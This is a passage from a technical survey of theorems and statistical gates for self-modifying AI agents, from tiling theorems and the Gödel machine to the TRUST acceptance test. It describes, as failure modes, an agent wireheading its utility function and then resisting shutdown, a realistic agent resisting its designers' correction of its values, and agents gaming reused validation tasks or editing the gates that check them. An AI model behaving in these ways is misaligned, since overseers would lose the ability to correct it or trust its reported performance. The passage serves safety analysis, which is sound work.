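A free choice can also be worth more than a forced one. Suppose the robot will estimate the traffic before it reaches the fork. Turning left might then be worth 65 if the robot chooses it because of the estimate, but only 60 if the steering is locked. This violates Fine-Grained Fairness, which treats the two as equal. The proof still holds, because it requires only that a forced action be worth no more than the same action freely chosen.

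Harm arises in the opposite case, when an action is worth more if it is forced than if it is chosen freely. For example, a robot would have good reason to lock its steering if it would hesitate and brake halfway through a freely chosen turn, but not if the steering were locked.

### What a more realistic theorem would need

Demski and colleagues admit that their limits on self-modification are severe, though they think these could be weakened considerably. They expect some limits to remain for agents that learn from experience. If an agent changes itself permanently, the consequences may go on forever, and it could never finish observing them.

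Self-modifications in the model also always work. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, which Demski posted in early 2026, a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption. In the new model, the agent thinks any action might disrupt its own computation, and there is no separate class of self-modifying actions. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, which could damage its circuits by driving into a ditch as well as by opening its steering panel.

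Another difficulty is that the agent has to estimate the results of its own estimates. To assign a value to "whatever maximises expected utility", it needs probabilities for its own expected utilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues devised a system that allows probabilities to refer to themselves without contradiction, but Demski and colleagues note that no real computer could run it and suggest starting from logical induction instead.

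Logical induction and UDT are hard to combine. A UDT agent judges actions by its original probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. After calculating a digit of π, a strictly updateless agent would still bet as if the digit were equally likely to be odd or even.

Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice flips, which suggest, say, that heads has a probability of 95 percent. Whether it should pay depends on how the predictor decides about the $100:

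- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these particular practice flips, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10, or −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see. The coin is fair on average, so a policy of always paying is worth $45, as in the original puzzle.

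UDT 1.1 gives both answers when the uncertainty is about a coin. Nobody has worked out how to get the same behaviour when the uncertainty is about a calculation, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation. The agent's knowledge changes as it thinks, even if it sees nothing new. One option is to treat its entire list of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence that states all of today's probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor has given a probability to.

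Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences, so that each day's change in belief works like ordinary learning from evidence. The rules are not yet strict enough, because they allow an inductor to be certain that its probabilities will never change, which would make every change an event it had considered impossible. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they haven't proved one.

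Demski has since partly moved on from this work. According to *Abram Demski*, a page on the research he supervises at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He studies agents that do update on what they learn, and asks when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

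### Replacing faith with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 manuscript, tries to repair the original theorem by weakening Faith in Joint Argmax. It is unreviewed and hosted on the personal website of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics, so its proofs deserve more caution than those in a published paper.

The manuscript first lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the later steps do not enlarge the error, so the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most ε. The robot that was 90 percent sure of turning left valued its free choice at 59 instead of 60, so its ε was 1 and it preferred locking its steering by a margin of 1.

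To reduce the error, the manuscript has the agent face the same decision repeatedly and learn by a method taken from a 2023 paper by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. Each hypothesis in a set recommends a pair of actions and predicts a reward, and the agent tests these predictions against the rewards it receives. The manuscript argues that the agent's average shortfall from the best pair then approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

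The agent may also be wrong about which action its rule will select, which affects Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure. These errors also vanish on average if the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives and if, as with a logical inductor, no efficient trader can exploit its beliefs. Both conditions apply only to the sentences the agent uses to compare actions, not to everything it can express.

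An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors of the same size. Suppose the agent undervalues its free choice by 10 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), and makes no error in the other rounds. The first 10,000 rounds contain 100 of these errors, so the average error is 0.1, and it keeps falling toward zero. But the agent can still prefer to bind itself in round 10,000, and if the modification is permanent, doing so once binds it in every later round.

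### What the manuscript still assumes

The manuscript keeps Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness. It then offers three alternatives for the rest.

Under branch independence, the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. The agent must also have one action that is best whatever it does at the other observation. The manuscript uses a small example to show why this second condition isn't enough without branch independence. Action X brings 0.9 or 0.2 and action Y brings 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the agent's response to the other observation, so X is better by 0.1 in both cases. But if the agent gives the less favourable response whenever it chooses X and the more favourable one whenever it chooses Y, then X brings 0.2 and Y brings 0.8.

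The weaker domination condition requires the action the agent actually takes to be at least as good as any harmless alternative, whatever the agent's other response is. The agent can check this from its own estimates, but it may end up with a policy that satisfies the condition without being the best overall.

Both of these alternatives also assume that the action with the highest true value is not a self-modification, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If self-modification is never the best action, the agent only has to learn the true values to lose any preference for it. The manuscript claims to completely solve the problem of weakening omniscience under branch independence, but this premise makes the result weaker than that claim suggests.

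An agent that explores doesn't need the premise. It commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, while the share of rounds it spends on these trials falls towards zero. So it learns each pair's value from experience, as long as the pair's average reward stays the same. If Fine-Grained Fairness holds, it can also learn the value of a self-modification without making it. For example, the robot can learn the value of locking its steering to the left by opening and closing the panel and then turning left.

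A robot that comes to the same fork every day can do this. As the manuscript acknowledges, it doesn't help an agent that decides only once, such as one about to hand over control permanently.

In all three cases, the modified agent also keeps using the same system of probabilities. A newly built successor might have its own, and the manuscript leaves open how the first agent should judge such a successor.

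## Accepting self-modifications by known policy, by proof and by test

An agent can accept a self-modification because it knows the resulting policy, because it has proved that the change is an improvement, or because the changed version has done well in tests. Knowing the policy requires the most information, since the agent must know which action will follow each observation. A proof may establish only that the new version will achieve more than the old one. For a test, the agent needs only the new version's scores on a sample of tasks.

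### Agents that know the policy they install

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at every step, together with the policy that will choose its next action. To stay as it is, it picks its present policy again. In another version of the model, it chooses its next utility function, and its later self does whatever is best by that function. The agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one would do, so it can predict exactly what its later self would do after any observation.

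Their example is an agent that plays chess by submitting its moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The text interface has a bug, which lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent does so depends on how it values the future:

- **Hedonistic agents** judge each future step by the utility function they will have by then.
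- **Ignorant agents** judge the future by their present utility function, but predict it as if their present policy would go on choosing their actions.
- **Realistic agents** also use their present utility function, but predict the future from the policy they are about to install.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good chess earns 0.5 per step and careless chess earns 0.1. The agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ of 0.9 for each step it has to wait, so the most it can get in total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent can make a good move and leave itself alone, or make the same move and also install the constant function. It values these options as follows:

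| Agent | Leaves itself alone | Installs the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The realistic agent predicts that its later self will have no reason to play well. It assigns 0.5 to the present move and 0.1 to each later one, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, installing a constant utility function that gives a perfect score at every step is always an optimal policy. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and people may find the agent hard to stop. An ignorant agent doesn't see that modifying itself will change its later actions, so it is indifferent to whether it does. It may therefore damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover might by running into a rock and breaking its computer.

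Their theorem about realistic agents starts from an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic valuation. Whatever this agent goes on to observe, and however often it modifies itself, each action it takes is worth as much, by its original utility function, as the action its original policy would have taken. The proof is by induction:

1. The first policy chooses optimally, by assumption.
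2. Suppose the policy in charge at some step chooses optimally, and consider a next policy that would act worse than the original one after some possible observation.
3. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this policy is worth less than installing the original one.
4. An agent that chooses optimally won't install it. The next policy it does install must therefore act optimally after every observation it might receive.

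The result is a criterion guarantee, since it doesn't specify which of several equally good actions the agent will take. It also permits harmless modifications, such as code that makes the same decisions faster. Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, so the guarantee holds however the agent breaks ties.

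The theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a policy it installs might act badly in others. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues say this is the assumption they would most like to relax. An agent that didn't know its next policy couldn't calculate the 1.4 in the table.

Preserving the original utility function is also good only if that function is right. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant the agent to learn its values gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

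### Small errors that can grow

A realistic agent has to find the best option every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, put imperfect agents into the same model. They consider four imperfections:

- The agent's utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- Its probabilities for what it will observe are slightly wrong.
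- It discounts the future too steeply.
- It knows all these things correctly but doesn't always choose the best option, though its choice at the start is within ε of the best.

Losses can grow exponentially only if the agent optimises imperfectly. An agent that has slightly wrong knowledge but optimises perfectly never installs a policy that looks worse to it, so its later versions are no worse than the first. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.2 out of a possible 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000.

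An agent that chooses imperfectly can install a policy that will behave badly much later, because discounting makes the later damage look small. Suppose the damage at step *t* is δ, measured by someone who starts counting at that step. Seen from step 1, it is only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An agent whose first choice is within ε of the best can accept this if γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, which means that δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The loss can't exceed the total available, so the bound is:

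loss at step *t* ≤ min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.26 at step 10 and about 2.1 at step 30. By step 45 the agent may have lost all 10 units. Heavier discounting speeds this up: with γ at 0.5, the agent could lose everything by step 6, while with γ at 0.99 it would take almost 700 steps. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents' losses come within a factor of γ of the bound.

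The agent's loss, measured from the start, is still no more than 0.1, so it matters little to someone who really cares less about later steps. But designers may discount only because the distant future is too hard to compute, and they would then care about the loss at step 45 as much as a loss at any other step.

The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the loss after a rare observation can be much larger. Suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance of seeing a certain signal at the first step. A modification that forfeits everything after that signal loses 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09 on average, so an agent with an ε of 0.1 could make it.

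These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They also assume nobody corrects the agent. They wonder whether an agent that knew about its errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that its reasoning about those errors could be wrong by the same amount.

### The Gödel machine's target theorem

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine doesn't need to know its next policy. While it runs, it searches for proofs about possible rewrites of its own code, and it makes a rewrite only after proving what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

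> Expected utility is higher if the machine makes this rewrite now than if it keeps running its present code, including the search for other rewrites.

The second half makes the standard stricter than "better than the present code". Suppose a rewrite would free some memory by deleting the proof searcher, after which the machine could expect a utility of 70. If the machine keeps searching instead, it has a 10 percent chance of finding a rewrite worth 200, and otherwise it expects 60. Searching is then worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 74, so the machine should reject the first rewrite, even though it is better than running the present code with no further rewrite.

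The theorem takes into account everything that follows from a rewrite, so it also covers changes to the parts of the machine that make or check changes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a single target theorem that collapses all the levels of self-improvement into one. The machine therefore needs no separate theory of how to improve its self-improvement.

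Such proofs are hard to find, partly because the machine first needs a formal description of its code, hardware and environment. This description can include probabilities, so randomness isn't a problem in itself. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is getting a suitable model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. For instance, an engineer may find that a neural network learns better at a lower learning rate without being able to derive this from the network's code and a description of the images it will process.

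The machine also has to value a search it hasn't carried out. In the example, it needed to know that the search had a 10 percent chance of finding something worth 200. It can't predict which rewrite the search would find, because predicting the rewrite would mean having already found it, so it has to prove something general about the value of its later choices. It also has to trust what its later versions prove, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

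Zhang and colleagues also claim that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement. As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out proofs about particular modifications. A Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps its present code, so it may never improve. Zhang and colleagues report that working systems have dropped the proof requirement and rely on statistical approximations or benchmark scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and judges the results by testing them.

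### A certificate in place of a proof

A modified version can score higher on a benchmark by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the Gödel machine's rule that every change must be justified, but accept a statistical certificate as justification. They fix a source of test cases and define a version's utility U as its average score on cases from that source. A certificate is a test that a candidate has at most probability α of passing if its U is no higher than the present version's.

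An agent that runs many such tests will eventually accept a modification by mistake unless the tests become stricter. Wu and colleagues therefore set a lifetime limit δ on the probability of even one mistake, and require the levels α₁, α₂, α₃, … to add up to no more than δ. One way is to give test number *k* the level δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. If δ is 5 percent, the levels are 2.5 percent, 0.83 percent, 0.42 percent and so on, and they never add up to more than 5 percent. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances of each, so with a probability of at least 95 percent U never goes down, however long the process lasts.

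The certificate establishes less than the target theorem. It compares two versions only on one kind of test, not on everything that would follow from installing each. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements. The system must not be able to change the part that runs the tests and keeps track of the levels, just as the space probe must not be able to disconnect its fuel checker.

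In one run, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a program that sorts images into 100 categories. The candidate was the same program after further training at a lower learning rate. They tested both versions on 25,000 images drawn at random, with repeats, from a pool of about 50,000. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 of them and the old version alone on 954, so they installed the candidate. The next candidate had looked better during development, but on a new sample it alone was right 401 times and its predecessor alone 405 times, so they kept the predecessor. On a separate set of images, the first change had raised accuracy from 65.36 to 77.35 percent, and the rejected candidate would have scored 77.39 percent.

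This run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues measured that in 2,000 simulations of a program that chooses settings for a numerical calculation. When the program adopted any setting that did better on eight sample tasks, in 76.5 percent of the simulations it made at least one change that brought no improvement. With certificates this never happened, and the program solved 77.66 percent of its tasks instead of 75.82, but it needed almost nine times as many comparisons. With a simpler rule, which tested each candidate at a constant level of 5 percent, the program also made no such changes in this experiment, and it needed fewer comparisons than with certificates.

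The lifetime limit also makes it harder for good changes to pass later. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, a candidate with a real but modest advantage passes 28.7 percent of the time at the 5 percent level, but only 4.6 percent of the time at the level reserved for the tenth test. A revised version of the paper no longer counts several of its earlier results with image classifiers and a simulated lunar lander as certified improvements, because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

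### TRUST

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tolerate some mistakes so that more improvements can get through. Their method, TRUST, is for agents that change the prompts, memory, tools and procedures around a fixed language model. In each round, a proposer suggests a change, and a gate accepts or rejects it.

#### What counts as a mistake

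The criterion is a version's average score J, between 0 and 1, over tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. Let Δ be the candidate's J minus the present version's. A candidate is unacceptable if Δ is −ε or lower, where ε is a tolerance. If ε is 0.10, a candidate that scores 0.12 lower than the present version is unacceptable, but one that scores 0.05 lower is not.

The false evolution rate is the expected proportion of unacceptable changes among those the gate accepts. If the gate accepts five changes in a run and one is unacceptable, the proportion for that run is 20 percent. A run with no accepted changes counts as 0. Gao and colleagues want to keep the average over runs below a budget *q*, which they set at 30 percent, though a single run may exceed it.

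#### The evidence threshold

To test a candidate, the gate runs it and the present version on the same tasks, one at a time. The evidence works like a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with 1 and bets on each task that the candidate is acceptable. If D is the candidate's score minus the present version's on a task, the gate first converts it to Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the capital by

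1 + η(Y − *u*)/*u*,

where η is the share of the capital at stake and *u* is the highest average Y that an unacceptable candidate could have. With a tolerance of 0.10, *u* is (1 − 0.10)/2 = 0.45, leaving aside a correction for reused tasks. Suppose η is 0.5. If only the candidate solves a task, the capital grows by a factor of about 1.61. If only the present version solves it, the capital halves, and if they score the same, it grows by a factor of about 1.06.

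The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. At an α of 1 percent, the threshold is 100, which ten wins in a row are enough to reach. If the candidate is unacceptable, the bets are on average no better than fair, so the expected capital never exceeds 1. Because the capital also can't be negative, it has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. This bound holds whenever the gate stops, so the gate can accept a strong candidate early.

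With these settings, 86 ties in a row would also be enough. A candidate that changes nothing can therefore pass, because matching the present version is within the tolerance.

#### The error budget

The gate sets α for each round from the remaining budget. By default, it divides the budget evenly across rounds, so with *q* at 30 percent and 30 rounds, each round uses 1 percent. The level α is this amount multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, up to a fixed maximum. It is 1 percent before the first acceptance and 5 percent after four, when the threshold has fallen from 100 to 20.

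The levels can rise because a mistake adds less to the proportion when the gate has accepted more changes. If the gate has already accepted four changes and the next is a mistake, that mistake is one of at least five accepted changes, so it adds at most 1/5 to the proportion. The chance of making it is at most 5 percent, and 5 percent of 1/5 is 1 percent, the amount the round used up. The amounts for all the rounds add up to at most *q*.

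A language model reads the history and allocates more of the budget to candidates that look promising. It does this before the test starts and can't allocate more than remains, so the limit on mistakes holds even if its choices are poor. In one comparison, the agent's final score was 44.9 percent with this help and 43.8 percent without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

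#### The assumption about reused tasks

Fresh tasks for every round would be expensive, so the gate reuses the same pool. The proposer also learns from earlier results, so it may propose changes that help on those tasks but not on others. Gao and colleagues deal with this by raising *u* in proportion to the chance that the gate has used the next task before. If it has used every task in the pool, *u* rises by the full amount, β.

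The guarantee then depends on the assumption that, on reused tasks, the average Y of an unacceptable candidate is at most β above the usual limit. β is set at 0.01, which is worth 2 points of score, so the assumption allows a candidate that is really 10 points worse to look only 8 points worse on reused tasks, but not 7. If the proposer had stored the answers to the whole pool, a much worse candidate could look better than the present version, and the theorem would no longer apply.

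Gao and colleagues have no way to work out the right β from data. In their trials on one benchmark, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement fell from 23 percent when β was 0 to zero when β was 0.03. However, the agent's final score improved most when β was 0.01, because a larger correction also kept out useful changes.

#### The experiments

They tested the gate on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic and similar reasoning; and APPS, which consists of programming problems. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. For each pairing of benchmark and model, they did five runs of 30 self-improvement rounds each, with 200 tasks for validation and another 300 for measuring the results.

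They compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher validation score, and with PACE, which limits the chance of a mistake in each round separately. They also included two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate. One accepted nothing at all, and the other accepted only three changes in all its runs. The averages for the other gates over the six combinations are:

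| | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gain in score (points) | 23.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no improvement | 45.59% | 1.1% | 2.78% |
| Improving candidates accepted | 51% | 8% | 14% |
| Maximum drawdown (points) | 4.963 | 0.01 | 0.047 |

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier score to a later one in the same run. TRUST's was about a hundredth of the greedy gate's. But their final gains were much closer, and the greedy gate did better on two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepts many bad changes but also half of the good ones, whereas TRUST rejects about six out of seven good ones. PACE made fewer mistakes than TRUST but also gained less.

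The standard errors that Gao and colleagues report imply that the 2.78 percent comes from only two of TRUST's 30 runs. Half of the changes accepted in one of these runs, and a third of those accepted in the other, brought no improvement.

The table's figures also use a stricter measure than the theorem does. They count every accepted change that brought no improvement, while the theorem counts only changes that lose 10 points or more. A low figure is therefore good news, but the theorem guarantees much less. It allows up to 30 percent of accepted changes, on average, to lose at least 10 points each, and it sets no limit on smaller losses. Ten accepted changes could each lose 5 points, for a total loss of 50, without violating it. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers studying updates to medical software had already described this kind of gradual decline, under the name "bio-creep".

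### Limits on how far a learner may change itself

An agent can also change what it is able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, such as *x*² − 0.25. Raising the polynomial's degree lets the learner draw more complicated boundaries and fit its data at least as well as before. With degree 9, it can fit any labelling of ten points, even a random one, so a perfect fit to ten examples would be no evidence that it can classify an eleventh correctly.

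The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues call a family learnable if some number of examples, the same for every source of data, is enough for the learner to reliably get close to the best rule in the family. By a classical theorem, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

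Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to all the rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. If this collection has a finite VC dimension, the agent can still learn in this sense. Otherwise, no number of examples is enough for every source of data. A separate limit for each version isn't sufficient, because an agent that raises the degree by one at every step always has a finite degree but can eventually reach any degree.

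The agents in their model make a change only after proving that it will immediately raise their utility. This doesn't protect them, because a valid proof can still concern the wrong criterion. If utility rewards a good fit and greater flexibility, an agent can correctly prove at every step that a higher degree is better, and so lose the ability to learn.

Their remedy is to accept a change only if it reduces the error on validation data by a set margin and the new version belongs to a family whose VC dimension is below a cap. The designers choose the family before they see the validation data. The margin is large enough to cover the greatest gap between measured and true error for any member of the family, plus an extra amount τ. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error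 of 10 percent, and τ is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

The same validation data can be used for all of these changes, because the margin covers every rule in the family at once, including rules that the agent chose based on earlier results. TRUST needs an assumption about reused tasks to reuse data this way. Avoiding that assumption puts a fixed limit on what the agent can become, and a larger family requires either a larger margin or more data.

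The agent must also not edit the gates. If it can edit the rule that approves changes, some safeguard must ensure that the edited rule keeps the cap, and the agent might be able to edit that safeguard too. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring every such edit to preserve the cap, but say they haven't fully solved the problem.

### From every case to the average case

A proof that a sorting program works covers every list, including lists unlike any people have tried. By contrast, TRUST, the Statistical Gödel Machine and the two-gate rule all limit errors in an average over a fixed distribution of tasks. An update can raise this average and still fail completely at some tasks.

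Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's tasks involve medicine doses and that it scores 0.9 on them. An update lowers this score to 0 but adds 0.05 to the score on every other task. The average rises by about 0.04 (0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.9), so accepting the update isn't a mistake by any of the definitions above. A validation pool of 200 tasks would contain two dose tasks on average, and has a 13 percent chance of containing none. Wu and colleagues state that their method puts no limit on catastrophic losses in rare cases.

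The guarantee also stops holding if the mix of tasks changes. If a hospital starts using the agent and 60 percent of the agent's tasks now involve doses, the same update lowers the average by 52 points. The earlier test was correct, but for a different mix of tasks. The test results give no guarantee for kinds of tasks that the pool never contained.

Designers can choose a stricter criterion, such as "never recommends a dangerous dose", and test for that, but a test can only put an upper limit on how often a successor violates it. Wu and colleagues observed no mistakes in 2,000 simulated runs and calculated an upper limit of about 0.19 percent for the true error rate. If a successor passed 2,000 trials without a dangerous recommendation, the same limit would still allow about 1,900 dangerous recommendations in a million decisions, and nobody could predict which decisions those would be.

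An agent that can't predict its successor can still test it without understanding its code or following its reasoning, as long as the agent can score the results. Scoring is easy when the result is a program that must pass a set of checks, but hard when it is a plan whose effects will take years to appear.

An agent can also combine the two methods. The proof about the space probe's fuel covers kinds of action that nobody has tested, but it assumes a limit on the engine's fuel use. The designers' evidence for that limit comes from engine tests, so they can be no more confident in the proof's conclusion than those tests justify.
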